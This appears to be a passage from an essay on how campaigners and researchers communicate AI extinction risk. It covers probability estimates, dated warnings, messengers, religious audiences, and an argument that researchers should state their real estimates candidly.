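MIRI also asks people to pledge to march in Washington, but the march will happen only if 100,000 others pledge too. This is a sensible answer to people who think a protest is pointless because nobody else will come. But if the total stays far below 100,000, those people could become more convinced that they were right.

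### Probabilities and dates

Vague words make a warning hard to interpret. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader might take this to mean a 2% chance and another 40%. A numerical estimate would be clearer than these phrases if the speaker also stated whose estimate it is, what period it covers and what it assumes companies and governments will do.

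Admitting uncertainty need not weaken the case for a policy. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 25% and another at 90%, and both think a law would halve it. In the simple model of support, where a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and the law costs 5, the law is worth having whenever the risk is above 10%. Both researchers would therefore support the law, but an audience that hears them debate only their estimates may not realize that they agree on it.

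Warnings that include dates are riskier. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, discusses Jacob Coxon's remark that AI's own developers think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". People who repeat the remark may drop the "could" and turn it into a deadline. Davila Montenegro also points out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will kill everyone by then, and that each of these predictions needs its own argument.

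Instead of giving a date, a communicator can tie the warning to an event, such as the first AI system that can improve itself without human help. This avoids the risk that a predicted date passes without disaster, but the warning sounds less urgent, and the public may not notice when the event happens.

Personal details can make a timescale vivid. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that Soares stopped saving because he believes AI could cause human extinction within the next decade. His decision is good evidence that he is sincere, but it could also make him sound resigned to extinction, even though he spends his working life trying to prevent it.

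### Choosing the messenger

AI researchers have relevant expertise, and those who resign from well-paid jobs to warn of AI risk have less financial reason to exaggerate. Executives know the technology too, but they profit from it. In *A case for courage*, Soares suggests answering sceptics by pointing to the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who share the concern. This may not work with conservatives, since those in the Engagious focus groups found a warning that cited AI executives unconvincing.

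Relying on one famous person is also risky, because opponents can discredit the message by discrediting that person. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI said it wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, partly because he had too little time and energy to do more.

### Rewriting a fatalistic warning

Imagine a campaigner who writes:

> There is a 30% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2040. The companies will never stop, and no law can make them.

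The campaigner wrote the second sentence in frustration and actually thinks a law would help. They can rewrite the warning in four steps without lowering the stated risk.

1. **Add the condition.** "If companies keep building more powerful AI without independent inspection, there is a 30% chance that it will wipe out humanity by 2040."
2. **Add a policy and its expected effect.** "A law could let inspectors test each system during training and stop work on any that failed. I think that would cut the risk to about 20%."
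3. **Admit the uncertainty.** "These are my own estimates, and other researchers' are much lower or higher."
4. **Give people something to do together.** "The bill is six votes short. Forty thousand people have written to their senators, so please write to yours."

The first step changes the meaning slightly, because 30% is now the risk without inspection. If the campaigner thinks the law has a one in four chance of passing, their overall estimate is 27.5% (three-quarters of 30% plus a quarter of 20%). The date is still needed, because "a 30% chance" means little without a time period.

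| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Explaining a policy that would work | Good evidence, mostly from health messages |
| Mentioning that others are acting | Some evidence, from a climate message about successful collective action |
| Giving a probability | Weak evidence, from an experiment with frost forecasts |
| Adding the condition | Judgement |
| Admitting that experts disagree | Judgement |
| Admitting that a 20% risk would remain | Judgement |

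Admitting that the law would leave a 20% risk may even reduce support by making it seem weak, but the reason to admit it is honesty. The rewritten version would be a lie if the campaigner believed that no law would help.

### Religious audiences

Religious leaders who speak about AI tend to stress human responsibility. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI. At the launch of the letter, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed", meaning that people must stop it from becoming an instrument of domination, exclusion and death (Vatican, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In the address, he discussed autonomous weapons and unfair algorithms but not human extinction.

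Leo also told his listeners not to fear AI, and offered the example of Nehemiah, who organised a discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem. He quoted the apostle Paul's advice to "keep awake", which comes from a passage that says the day of the Lord will come "like a thief in the night". Leo used this text about the end times to call for watchfulness over technology, so a Christian who expects Christ's return could accept the message without giving up that belief.

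Evangelical leaders have made similar statements. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention declared in a statement of principles that humans alone are responsible for moral decisions and must not hand that responsibility to AI. It also told Christians not to fear new technology, because God is sovereign over history. Kane and Perry's climate experiment suggests that the idea of human responsibility could raise concern about AI and the idea of God's sovereignty could lower it.

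In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump about the risk of humans losing control of AI. They wanted AI that could cure diseases, but not machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control.

Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Vatican in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023. One of its principles is that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. That principle rules out blaming the machine, but it does not settle which systems companies should be allowed to build.

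Research on climate change suggests that religious messengers can help, within limits. Schuldt and colleagues (2017) found that Americans first shown a photograph of Pope Francis were more likely than others to call climate change a moral issue. But in a survey about his encyclical on the environment, Li and colleagues (2016) found that conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned about climate change than those who hadn't. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also rated him as less credible on climate change. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some people will change their opinion of the messenger before they change their politics. Religious leaders may find AI easier to discuss while the parties remain less divided over it than over climate change.

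### May a communicator soften the warning?

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 80%, thinks the best available law would lower it only to 72%, and worries that saying so will make people despair. May the researcher tell the public that the risk is serious but manageable?

The argument from honesty is that experts should not withhold frightening information about AI risk from the public. People's lives are at stake, and they cannot make sensible choices if experts decide what they can bear to know. In the early 1960s, most American doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients to spare them distress. Within twenty years, nearly all doctors disclosed them, and many patients said they wanted the truth.

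Researchers, like doctors, can choose their words, and they have no duty to begin every conversation with the worst news. But this only justifies choosing what to emphasise. A researcher can give a talk about jobs without mentioning extinction. If someone in the audience asks how likely extinction is, a researcher who believes the chance is higher than 10% would be lying if they answered "10%", and answering "manageable" would be almost as misleading.

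The argument from consequences is that a small deception is worth it if it helps to prevent extinction. In the simple model of support, a law that lowers the risk from 80% to 72% is worth 8, more than its cost of 5. If hearing the 80% figure makes people so hopeless that they think the law would remove only a twentieth of the risk, they value it at 4 and oppose it. If the researcher had said 60%, and people had still believed that the law would remove a tenth of the risk, they would have valued it at 6 and supported it.

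But softening the estimate can easily go too far. If the researcher says 20%, the same law reduces the risk by only 2 percentage points, and people oppose it because the danger seems small. To regain their support, the researcher would have to claim that the law removes more than a quarter of the risk, which is a second deception. False reassurance would certainly be wrong, and it may not prevent any harm, because the argument for it depends on high estimates causing despair. Polls show little sign of that, since the Americans who are most pessimistic about AI are also the most supportive of regulation.

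The researcher could also be mistaken about the risk. Critics can find the error if the researcher states their real estimate and the reasons for it, but if the researcher gives a figure chosen for its effect, critics will be arguing with an estimate the researcher doesn't hold.

Trust is another reason to be candid. A reader commenting on *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a post by a former teacher who writes for MIRI, argues that saying what you mean builds credibility because so few people in public life do it. It is also hard to hide that a warning has been softened. MIRI has already said publicly that people at other organisations hold stronger views in private than in public, which gives listeners a reason to doubt those organisations' milder statements.

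Candour about a high estimate can also reduce trust. A researcher who puts the risk of disaster at 80% may seem like a crank, and will look foolish to many if decades pass without one. But the researcher can limit the loss of trust by explaining the estimate, admitting how uncertain it is and saying what would change their mind. They can also honestly explain why a law that removes a tenth of the risk is worth passing. The arguments for candour also rule out exaggeration, so a researcher who thinks the risk is 5% should not say 50% to make people act.
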